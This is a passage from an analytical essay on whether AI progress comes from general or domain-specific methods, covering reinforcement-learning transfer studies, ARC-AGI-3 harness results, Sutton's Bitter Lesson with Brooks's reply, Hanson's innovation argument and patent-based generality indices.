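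Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved every row. Its gains on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics averaged about 21 points, but the planning test supplied two-thirds of that. Without it, the average gain was 9.5 points. (The paper prints an average score of 60.0 for the four tests after reinforcement learning, but the individual scores average 51.0.)

Imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but seriously harmed its performance on other tasks. Both methods used the same problems, so the training procedure can determine whether a model loses other abilities as it improves at mathematics. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less damage.

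Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached the negative conclusion. Their starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had already learned to reason in steps by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained three copies by reinforcement learning, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend on knowledge. They ran 16 tests, including questions on law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.13 points and lowered it across the other two areas by 1.81 points, both statistically significant changes. Programming results improved, so the loss was in the knowledge subjects.

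The copy trained on knowledge subjects got significantly better at mathematics but significantly worse at knowledge subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. That would explain the gain in mathematics but not the loss in the subjects the copy was trained on.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both experiments, training on mathematics helped with programming but did little or nothing for medicine and similar subjects. Even in the positive study, healthcare questions showed the smallest gain of the four outside reasoning tests, at 2.6 points. Huan and colleagues tested more subjects that resemble mathematics, while Hu and colleagues tested more that rely on remembered facts and judgement.

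The starting models probably matter too. A model fresh from pre-training often answers badly because it doesn't follow instructions or give its answer in the required form, and training on any subject can correct this. A score of 10.7% on the planning test looks like that kind of failure, so some of the jump to 65.4% may have little to do with mathematical skill. The distilled model that Hu and colleagues used had less room for this kind of improvement. When they repeated the mathematics training on another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. They count this as further evidence of weak transfer because scores within mathematics rose by 6.47 points, but by their own test both gains were statistically significant.

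The models also differed in size by a factor of about nine. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models in the same family transfer better, so size alone is not an obvious explanation. To work out how much each factor contributed, someone would have to run both starting models through both sets of tests.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on one of six domains at a time, using 3,000 problems per domain, and tested every model on all six. They kept training until accuracy levelled off, so that early gains in following instructions would not decide the result. Accuracy in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on almost any domain. Accuracy on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved much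 less unless the model had trained on that domain.

Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that pre-training had already exposed the models to a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning in any domain made this knowledge easier to use. If so, some apparent transfer is only better use of what the models had already learned. This would also explain why training on knowledge subjects improved performance in mathematics in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each domain the pre-training data contained.

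Training on mathematics or science can add little skill at other kinds of reasoning, such as zebra puzzles, which ask for the arrangement of people and houses that fits a list of clues. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, and it scored 39.4% on the puzzles. Three other teams had trained the same base model on mathematics or science, and their models scored 1% or less. All four models scored between 15.6% and 17.5% on a test of competition mathematics, so a mathematics benchmark would not have predicted the difference.

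Training on harder problems can make a model more specialised. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training set, accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, but accuracy on a simple programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A team that tested only mathematics would have missed the drop in programming.

Even for the same two subjects, studies differ on whether training on one helps or hurts the other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped with puzzles and often hurt programming. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports slight gains in programming and losses on zebra puzzles in larger models. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that practice at games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8%, although the model stayed poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization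 Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, and found that training on one domain improved another in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on another.

Models that act over many steps, usually called agents, show a similar mixture. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Performance in the other environments usually improved, but much less than in the training environment, and sometimes it fell. Small changes to training can help. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), adding irrelevant details to the descriptions an agent receives consistently made it more robust in unfamiliar environments.

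### A sound method that did not carry over

These experiments don't show what a model has learned when it fails to transfer. It may have learned a trick that works only on the training problems, or a sound method that it doesn't use on new ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built an artificial task in which they could observe the model's method.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a short program that turns one string of digits into another, together with a target output, and had to find two inputs that would produce it. Suppose the program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. The target 23 has four possible inputs: 23, 28, 73 and 78. A solver can derive them one position at a time, since only 2 and 7 give a 2 and only 3 and 8 give a 3. It can also guess whole strings and check each one. For a four-digit target, working by position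 takes at most 40 checks, while guessing can take up to 10,000. For ten digits, the figures are 100 and 10 billion.

After reinforcement learning on 18 such programs, the model solved problems from six unseen programs with about 90% accuracy, and it derived its answer 85% of the time. Pang and Wang then tested it on harder problems of the same form. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs instead of two, but fell to 6% on programs whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. On the three hardest sets, the model derived its answers less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space.

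So the model had learned a sound method and could apply it to new programs, but still dropped it when the problems changed. Pang and Wang largely fixed this by mixing in problems that have only one correct input. These were no harder than the originals and less like the final test, which asked for several answers. Yet the share of derived answers on the difficult sets almost doubled, and accuracy rose sharply. This is probably because training rewards derivation more reliably when each step has a single certain answer.

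This supports Ngo's idea that wider coverage can produce transfer. However, the extra problems worked because they rewarded the right method, and variety alone might not have produced transfer. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, and another language model classified the methods.

### Ng's account of piecemeal progress

Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, thinks developers still do most of the work of making a model broad. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he grants that training on the public web gave language models far wider knowledge than earlier systems had. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open text. To improve a model in a particular programming language or a niche of finance, they may have to find or generate relevant data, clean it, remove duplicates and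 paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

Ng contrasts this with people, who have read vastly less text and practised far less on computers but can handle a much wider range of tasks. He still expects piecemeal work, along with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep driving rapid improvement.

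His description of the work is plausible, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers stopped doing it. A company may collect data for every niche because that is the surest way to gain a few points, even if its model would have gained most of them anyway. Only a test on a withheld domain can show how much the extra work added. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, a model improved at programming and science with no new training in either. The comparison with people also leaves out Ngo's point that evolution had already trained the human brain before anyone learned to read.

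The strongest answer to Ng would be success in a domain that nobody had prepared the model for.

### Unfamiliar games and the software around the model

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed for this purpose. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 others private, with intentionally different mechanics. At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it completely.

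The score rewards learning with few moves. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the program needs a, the program earns

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, so taking twice as many actions as the person earns only 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps any game from exceeding 100%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a program won 60% of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

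To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the screen, passes on its actions, controls what it can see of earlier turns and may give it tools. A harness can contain a lot of its designers' knowledge. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation takes this as evidence that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But the game with the high score was not one of the three, so the harness seems to have carried over unevenly rather than not at all.

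In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that contain no advice about the games. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, so it compares models under equal, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what the model can do with the support its maker intended. It uses memory features OpenAI built for its own model, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so the model can keep using them. The table shows scores on the 55 semi-private games by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

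| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When both use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

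The gap looks much more like the effect of a general memory aid than of specialisation to the test. Nothing in the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, refers to grids, levels or goals, and the same features would be useful in a long programming job. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast, as one would expect if the model no longer had to work out the same things again. In the row with no reasoning, the adapter still added more than 60 points even though there was little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game.

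The adapter is also specialised because OpenAI designed it for its own models. Memory may also help more in these games than elsewhere, since their rules never change and an observation from the first level can still matter in the last. Testers could find out how general the adapter is by running Astra with and without it on long tasks in other domains, and by giving rival models an equivalent.

Neither score shows whether Astra's skill at the games is transfer. The foundation had warned that a developer can train on millions of generated puzzles resembling a benchmark, so that the private problems are no longer really new. It believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Preparing a model this way is harder for the new benchmark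 because its private games differ from the public ones, but a developer could still train on a wide variety of invented grid games. Showing how much such games contributed would require a version of Astra trained without them, which only OpenAI could make.

With that reservation, the result counts against the strongest form of Ng's view. In April 2026 the foundation wrote that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". In a September comment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, a member of the foundation's board, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and learning efficiently. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

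### If adding a domain becomes cheap

The distinction may matter less in practice if a developer could add any domain overnight at little cost, since customers would hardly notice whether a model had general skills or thousands of trained ones. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute makes a related argument, that automating AI research is the most direct path to explosive growth in AI abilities and does not depend on general-purpose agents.

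Parts of the work are already becoming easier. Cheng and colleagues combined six domains in one training run, and the resulting model did about as well in each as models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Programs can also do some of the adapting. When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the 25 public games from letting the harness improve itself. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harnesses to be built into the models eventually. For example, people first got GPT-3 to reason in steps through prompting, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1.

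A system that could prepare itself for any new domain would be general in an important sense, even if each skill it learned were narrow. As with AlphaZero, the general part would be the procedure for acquiring skills.

But training a model on a domain once isn't always enough. Pang and Wang trained a model thoroughly on its task, but it failed when the lengths of the strings changed, so they would have had to train it on such variations too. New training can also damage old skills, as training on the harder mathematics problems damaged simple programming.

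The biggest obstacle is getting feedback. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, so one pass through a domain with their settings needs 48,000 graded answers. If a computer can grade an answer in a second, that takes about 13 hours, or less if several computers share the work. If the answer is a company's strategy and the result takes five years to appear, nobody can collect 48,000 results. In such domains, including Ngo's example of the chief executive, a model will have to rely mostly on what it learned elsewhere, however cheap training becomes.

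## Which kind has dominated the history of AI

Today's AI systems combine techniques that work in many domains with extensive domain-specific work. People disagree about which has produced more of the field's progress. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, credits general methods that exploit computing power. Robin Hanson expects most of the value to come from many small, specific improvements, as he thinks it does in other industries.

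### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew his conclusion from 70 years of research. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of a unit of computing falls exponentially, so researchers will soon have far more of it than they have today.
2. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed. Building in their own knowledge of the domain is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it helps at first.
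3. Search and learning keep improving as computing power grows. Built-in knowledge reaches a plateau, and it can hold a system back by making it more complicated.
4. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.
5. In the long run, general methods that use computing power are therefore the most effective, by a large margin.

Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but he writes that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that researchers become attached to the one they have invested in. He wants them to stop building simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries into AI systems, and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

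A numerical example illustrates the first three steps. Suppose a program full of domain knowledge scores 60 points and gains 1 point each time the available computing doubles. A general program scores only 20 but gains 5 points per doubling, so it catches up after ten doublings and then pulls ahead. A researcher with a three-year grant would be right to choose the first program, even though the second eventually scores higher.

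### Whether computing power keeps growing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, the general program in the example would need 200 years to catch up. He also compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needs for computing with the 20 watts of a human brain.

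Researchers can also get more computing by paying for it. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) quote François Chollet saying that training runs had gone from $1 million to $100 million. At constant prices, a hundredfold increase in spending buys about 6.6 doublings of computing, or two-thirds of what the general program needs. Chollet guessed that the resulting models were only about twice as good. Higher spending has therefore helped Sutton's argument hold as chips improve more slowly, but budgets can't grow a hundredfold many more times.

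The third step is less secure. Hand-written rules stay the same however fast the computer is, so they fit Sutton's description well. But people can also build knowledge into the structure of a program that learns. In the controlled test on protein models, the large versions of both the plain Transformer and the design with specialised triangle operations used about 2.7 times as much computing as the small versions. The plain Transformer's accuracy rose by 0.02 and the specialised design's by 0.05. The specialised design gained more from the extra computing in this test, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

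### How much knowledge the winners contained

Sutton's four cases differ in how much domain knowledge the winning programs had.

| Case | Winner | General part | What people built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Deep Blue | Alpha-beta search | Chess features, opening moves and chess circuits |
| Go, 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Tree search and learning from self-play | The rules, the grid and the board's symmetry |
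| Speech, 1987–88 | A hidden Markov model | Statistical learning from recordings | Lists of the sounds in each word |
| Vision, 2012 | AlexNet | Learning from examples | Convolution and 1.3 million labelled pictures |

Go fits Sutton's argument best, because AlphaGo Zero improved when its designers removed human games and hand-made features. Chess supports him less than he suggests. Search beat programs that relied more on imitating human thought, but Deep Blue still needed a hand-written evaluation function.

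Sutton refers to a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. Koch and Peterson describe a later DARPA contest with the same outcome. In 1987, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, and the next year it won decisively against a larger field. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as sounds, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given signal. According to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's model, linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". The method had existed since the 1960s, but computers had been too weak and recordings too scarce to train it well. This is close to the pattern Sutton describes.

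Brooks argued most forcefully about vision. A convolutional network is good at labelling pictures partly because people designed it to recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks expected that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computing. Google's Vision Transformer, published the following year, dropped most of that design. Once it had enough pictures to learn from, it beat a leading convolutional network with less computing. Brooks overestimated the computing needed in this case, but he was right that built-in knowledge can replace a lot of data.

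Brooks's broader complaint was that AI still relies on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the network, choosing the training procedure, labelling the pictures and planning the chips. A network for self-driving cars misread a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because stop signs are red. Engineers could fix this by building in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or by collecting more labelled pictures. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge, and wants comparisons to include the total cost.

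For our question, it matters whether people do this work once or repeat it for every domain. Inventing the Transformer took ingenuity, but engineers in many domains then used the result. Labelling pictures, by contrast, has to be repeated for each new crop disease. In 2019, Brooks could fairly say that most machine-learning problems needed their own network design. Many domains now share one design, and pre-training on unlabelled text has removed much of the labelling. But Andrew Ng describes collecting data separately for each niche, which is the repeated work Brooks had in mind.

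Brooks also expected each new problem to need new special-purpose chips. That is less of a concern if many domains use similar networks. A chip that speeds up neural networks is specialised in one kind of calculation, but it can be used for text, images and proteins. The graphics processors that made AlexNet possible had been built for video games and film effects.

### The choice of cases

Sutton chose his cases after he knew the results, and all four suit his methods. Chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice. Speech and vision offer large collections of examples and clear measures of success. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, an introduction to a reprint of Sutton's essay, DeLong (2025) accepts that computing and general methods keep winning, but asks how wide a range of problems resembles search and learning. A medical team trying to predict the success of heart-lung transplants,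 for example, has only a few hundred past operations to learn from.

Two studies have looked beyond the four cases. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This is evidence of what researchers chose to work on, which may reflect fashion as well as results. The article also cites an experiment on actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement-learning programs in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. General methods for stabilising a network's training worked significantly better across a variety of tasks than improvements designed for reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence because the experiment compared the two kinds of improvement directly.

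The phrase "in the long run" also makes Sutton's conclusion hard to refute. If specialised parts still help in protein prediction, a supporter can answer that the field needs more computing or more time. To make the claim testable, the supporter would have to name an amount of computing at which those parts should stop helping.

### A pendulum or a single crossing

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the 2021 report from Stanford University's long-term AI study, AI100, instead compares the field to a pendulum swinging between general methods and hand-written knowledge. In the 1960s and 1970s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general problem-solving methods. In the 1980s, expert systems full of hand-written knowledge easily outperformed those methods. In the 2010s, large datasets and faster processors put general methods ahead again. The report also lists obstacles to further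 progress, including slower chips, expensive models and scarce data, and suggests that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end".

Five years later, deep learning is still dominant. To show that specialised design was still needed, the report cited the use of Transformers for language and convolutional networks for vision. That example was already out of date, since the Vision Transformer had appeared in 2020. The report's other example, Dr. Fill, has held up better. This program, which won a 2021 crossword tournament, combined deep learning with older search methods and knowledge of crosswords.

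Two swings are weak evidence that the history of AI follows a pendulum. The same history fits the race between the two programs, in which general methods lose while computing is scarce and overtake specialised ones once it is plentiful. In the race, general methods overtake only once in each domain, so there would be no swing back. The pendulum account also omits the statistical methods that took over speech recognition in the late 1980s, when expert systems were losing support. It classes expert systems as wholly specialised, although MYCIN's inference engine worked outside medicine.

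### What the benchmarks rewarded

Koch and Peterson argue that general learning methods came to dominate AI partly because of how research was evaluated. In its early years of funding AI, DARPA gave a few leading groups large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest instead. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* also notes, DARPA had enough money and authority to make this the norm, and so helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning.

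For the next 25 years, several families of learning methods competed, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Researchers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so they could recognise methods that learned well from little data. Later papers mostly reported accuracy alone, which favours methods that keep improving with more data.

In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000 and ran on graphics processors. Koch and Peterson counted papers on five approaches among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while those on other approaches stagnated, a result they call a "monoculture". Their count shows a falling share of a growing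 field more than the collapse suggested by *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which describes the other methods as having "rapidly faded away". Koch and Peterson add that millions of data scientists still use the older methods.

Deep learning could make more use of graphics processors and large datasets than its rivals could, which is the mechanism Sutton describes. But once deep learning was ahead, modifying it was the safest way to publish, and companies with a lot of data had good reason to fund it. Nobody knows how well its rivals would have done with the same investment.

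The later contest also provides less evidence about generality than the earlier one. In speech, a general statistical method beat rules that people had written for speech. But support vector machines and decision trees work in as many kinds of domain as neural networks do, so deep learning's victory over them was largely one general technique replacing others.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from innovation in general and reasons towards AI. He makes the case in posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts:

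1. In most industries, many small innovations together add more value than a few big ones.
2. Most of the value of tools likewise lies in specific tools, and relatively little in the most general.
3. Software follows this pattern, and AI has done so too.
4. There is no good reason to think that intelligence is an exception.
5. Broadly capable AI will therefore need a great many tools, none of them fully general.

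To support the first premise, Hanson cites research on innovation and gives the example of locomotives. The speed or efficiency of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, which a reader of his blog used to show how hard it is to measure the size of an innovation. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and each by itself added nothing to the explosion, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

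The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose there are 1,000 specific tools worth 1 unit each and five general tools worth 50 each. If engineers improve every tool by 10%, the specific tools gain 100 units and the general ones 25. If each general tool is worth 500 units instead, the general tools gain 250. Which group gains more therefore depends on how much of the total value lies in general tools. Hanson's evidence comes from what people learn at school and at work, and from the advantages of companies and nations, and doesn't include a measurement for AI.

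Specific and general tools also depend on each other. Economists call a technology "general purpose" if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further innovation in those industries. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, give electricity as an example. People first used it mainly for street lights and street railways. Most of the growth in productivity came later, from innovations such as household appliances and reorganised factories. An economist could credit a washing machine to its designers or to electricity. We would therefore expect many small innovations while a general technology spreads, so finding them doesn't show that general technologies matter little.

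Hanson points out that large teams build broadly capable programs such as operating systems, and that single innovations make less difference to these programs. He admits that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years. He says that if intelligence has ten parts, each could be big, but if it has 100,000, it isn't simple. He finds no sign that the human brain has a major new structure compared with the chimpanzee's, and attributes the human advantage to modest improvements that let people learn from one another. He acknowledges that someone could believe in a "mother lode" that research has not reached yet, and a record of small finds can't rule that out.

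Developments since 2019 have weakened Hanson's conclusion more than his first premise. Koch and Peterson found essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, although language models improved greatly in those years. They also quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared LeNet with modern networks in 2022 and found that the basic design had changed little. A few general techniques have therefore produced much more progress than Hanson's argument suggests. But language models also needed better chips, cleaner data and many small adjustments, and they learned a vast amount of detail from human writing. Hanson was also talking about systems with abilities as broad as a whole economy's, which nobody has built.

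### Four answers from one history

Sutton and Hanson may partly be measuring different things. Suppose a field has five domains and 11 techniques. One technique is general and raises the score by 6 points in every domain. The other ten are specialised, two for each domain, and each raises the score by 4 points in its own domain. Engineers have built 100 systems in each domain. Of those, 90 use the general technique, and each of the domain's two specialised techniques appears in 30.

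| Measure | General technique | Specialised techniques | General share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of techniques | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Points gained, added over domains | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Uses in systems | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Points gained times uses | 2,700 | 1,200 | 69% |

The specialised kind dominates by the first two measures and the general kind by the last two. Someone who reads a list of published papers will see a history like Hanson's, while someone who examines working systems will see one closer to Sutton's. The low success rate of published changes to the Transformer is another reason not to count techniques, since many may add nothing.

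The points gained are also hard to measure reliably. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should matter more than leaderboards, cites evidence that a method's superiority often depends on the chosen test set, and that changing the random starting point can alter the score by more than the reported gain.

Techniques also interact, so how much each one seems to contribute can depend on the order in which engineers add them. Suppose a system scores 50 points with neither of two techniques, 60 with the general one, 52 with the specialised one and 75 with both. If engineers add the general technique first, it seems to contribute 10 points and the specialised one 15. If they add the specialised technique first, it seems to contribute 2 points and the general one 23. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives 16.5 points to the general technique and 8.5 to the specialised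 one. This is a reasonable convention, but it requires test results for all four versions of the system, and most histories describe only the version with both techniques.

### Hanson's citation test

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citations to test how lumpy a field's progress is. Big advances should attract more citations than small ones, so citations should be spread more unequally in fields with lumpier progress. He cites a finding that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most disciplines, once researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year.

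Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average makes fields of different sizes comparable. In a small field, nine papers might have 5 citations each and a tenth 55, for an average of 10. In a larger field, nine might have 50 each and the tenth 550, for an average of 100. After the division, both fields have nine papers at 0.5 and one at 5.5, so they are equally lumpy. Hanson said it could change his mind if citations to recent machine-learning papers were much more unequal than this common pattern, but he expected they would not be.

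Hanson soon added that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its actual size. Suppose one field produces advances of sizes 100, 10 and 1, and another produces 12, 11 and 10. If the best advance in each field gets 60 citations, the second 30 and the third 10, their citation counts are identical, although the first field is far lumpier. He thought citations were unlikely to work this way and wanted clear evidence before accepting that they did.

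The possibility deserves more weight than he gave it. In the interview he said that even mathematics, with its few powerful results, has the same citation distribution as other fields. Either progress is equally lumpy everywhere, or citations are a poor way to detect the difference. One reason to favour the second explanation is that, according to the research he cites, papers with many citations are more likely to gain new ones. This makes the distribution unequal even when the papers don't differ much in value.

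Even a perfect measure of lumpiness would not answer our question, because a big advance can be specialised and a small one general.

| | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | The Transformer | Triangle operations in protein models |
| Small gain | Gated activations in language models | The penalty for crowding strong pieces in Arimaa |

If progress came mainly from many changes like gated activations, it would be smooth, as Hanson expects, even though the techniques were general. A few advances like the triangle operations, each in its own domain, would instead make progress lumpy and specialised.

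### The generality index

Hanson suggested that patents might be more directly relevant than papers, and economists have a measure of generality for them. They look at the fields of the later patents that cite an invention and calculate

G = 1 − Σ s²,

where s is each field's share of the citations and the sum runs over all fields. G is the probability that two citations picked at random, with replacement, come from different fields.

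| Shares of citations | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 and 25% | 1 − 4 × 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 1 − (0.49 + 3 × 0.01) | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 − 1 | 0 |

With N fields, G can't exceed 1 − 1/N, so dividing the fields more finely tends to raise it. Leaving out citations from the home field can also raise G. If the home field is the one with 70% in the second row, dropping it leaves three fields with equal shares and raises G from 0.48 to 0.67, although the invention is no more general.

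It also matters whether we apply the index to one patent or to a collection. If four patents from different fields are cited equally often, each only in its own field, then each patent has a G of 0, but their pooled citations have a G of 0.75. A high score for a whole technology can therefore come from a few general inventions or from many specialised ones.

### What the studies find

In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues calculated the index for US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. They identified AI patents in four ways, pooled the citations to each set, and left out citations within the same class.

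| How they identified AI patents | Patents | G, broad sections | G, narrow classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords such as "neural networks" | 54,145 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Citations of AI research | 178,004 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Keywords combined with patent classes | 158,652 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| A trained classifier | 595,047 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

All four sets look general, but the figure for all US patents together is higher. Pooling explains this, because patents as a whole get citations from every field even if most individual patents don't. Hötte and colleagues also calculated the average number of different classes that cite each patent. By that measure, all four AI sets are more general than patents overall. This comes closer to our question, although patents with more citations are usually cited by more classes.

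The results depend heavily on how AI is defined. About 732,000 patents count as AI under at least one of the four definitions, but only 1.4% of them count under all four. The period studied also ends before the recent language models, and citations take years to accumulate. Hötte and colleagues conclude that the results under every definition are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology.

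Job advertisements are available sooner. Goldfarb and colleagues used postings from 2010 to 2019, collected from more than 40,000 online job boards, to compare 21 emerging technologies. For each technology, they measured how evenly the postings were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. Machine learning and a group of related skills, such as data science and language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. The measures also helped predict later changes in patent-based measures, so they may identify a general technology early. But they only rank technologies and provide no threshold for counting one as general purpose.

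More recent patent counts support the same conclusion. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a June 2025 OECD analysis found patents on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in more than 21 areas. Software had 32,780 patents, life and medical sciences 5,994, and banking and finance 1,420. Scherer's *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach* (2026) reports that the World Intellectual Property Organization has since found such patents spreading to utilities and manufacturing.

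These counts show where people want to use AI, not how well it works there. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a patent analysis for the British government, found that recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, rose sharply in its keyword ranking between 2014 and 2023. By then, however, the Transformer had replaced them in most language work.

The evidence from scientific papers is more mixed. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, deep learning and AI have grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad domains it covers. Linear and logistic regression have stagnated or grown more slowly than output. But deep learning designs are still concentrated in computer science, and logistic regression is still common in medicine, where researchers have different standards for checking a result. Regression is also a general technique,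 so its relative decline is not evidence that general techniques are replacing specialised ones.

All these studies treat machine learning or AI as a single technology or a few large families. They are good evidence that it has spread widely, but they can't show whether the inventions within it are mostly general methods or adaptations to one industry, so they don't settle whether Sutton or Hanson is right.

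### A dataset that would settle more

Hanson asked people who disagree with him to build a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, and to find a group of AI programs in it with unusual scope, generality and lumpiness. A useful version would start from a list of techniques that includes the forgotten ones, and record for each:

- its home domain, with the boundaries between domains fixed in advance;
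- every other domain in which somebody tried it, including the failures;
- its gain in each domain over the best method without it, from repeated runs at several levels of computing;
- the work, data and computing that each adaptation needed;
- the number of systems that used it each year, and how much people used them.

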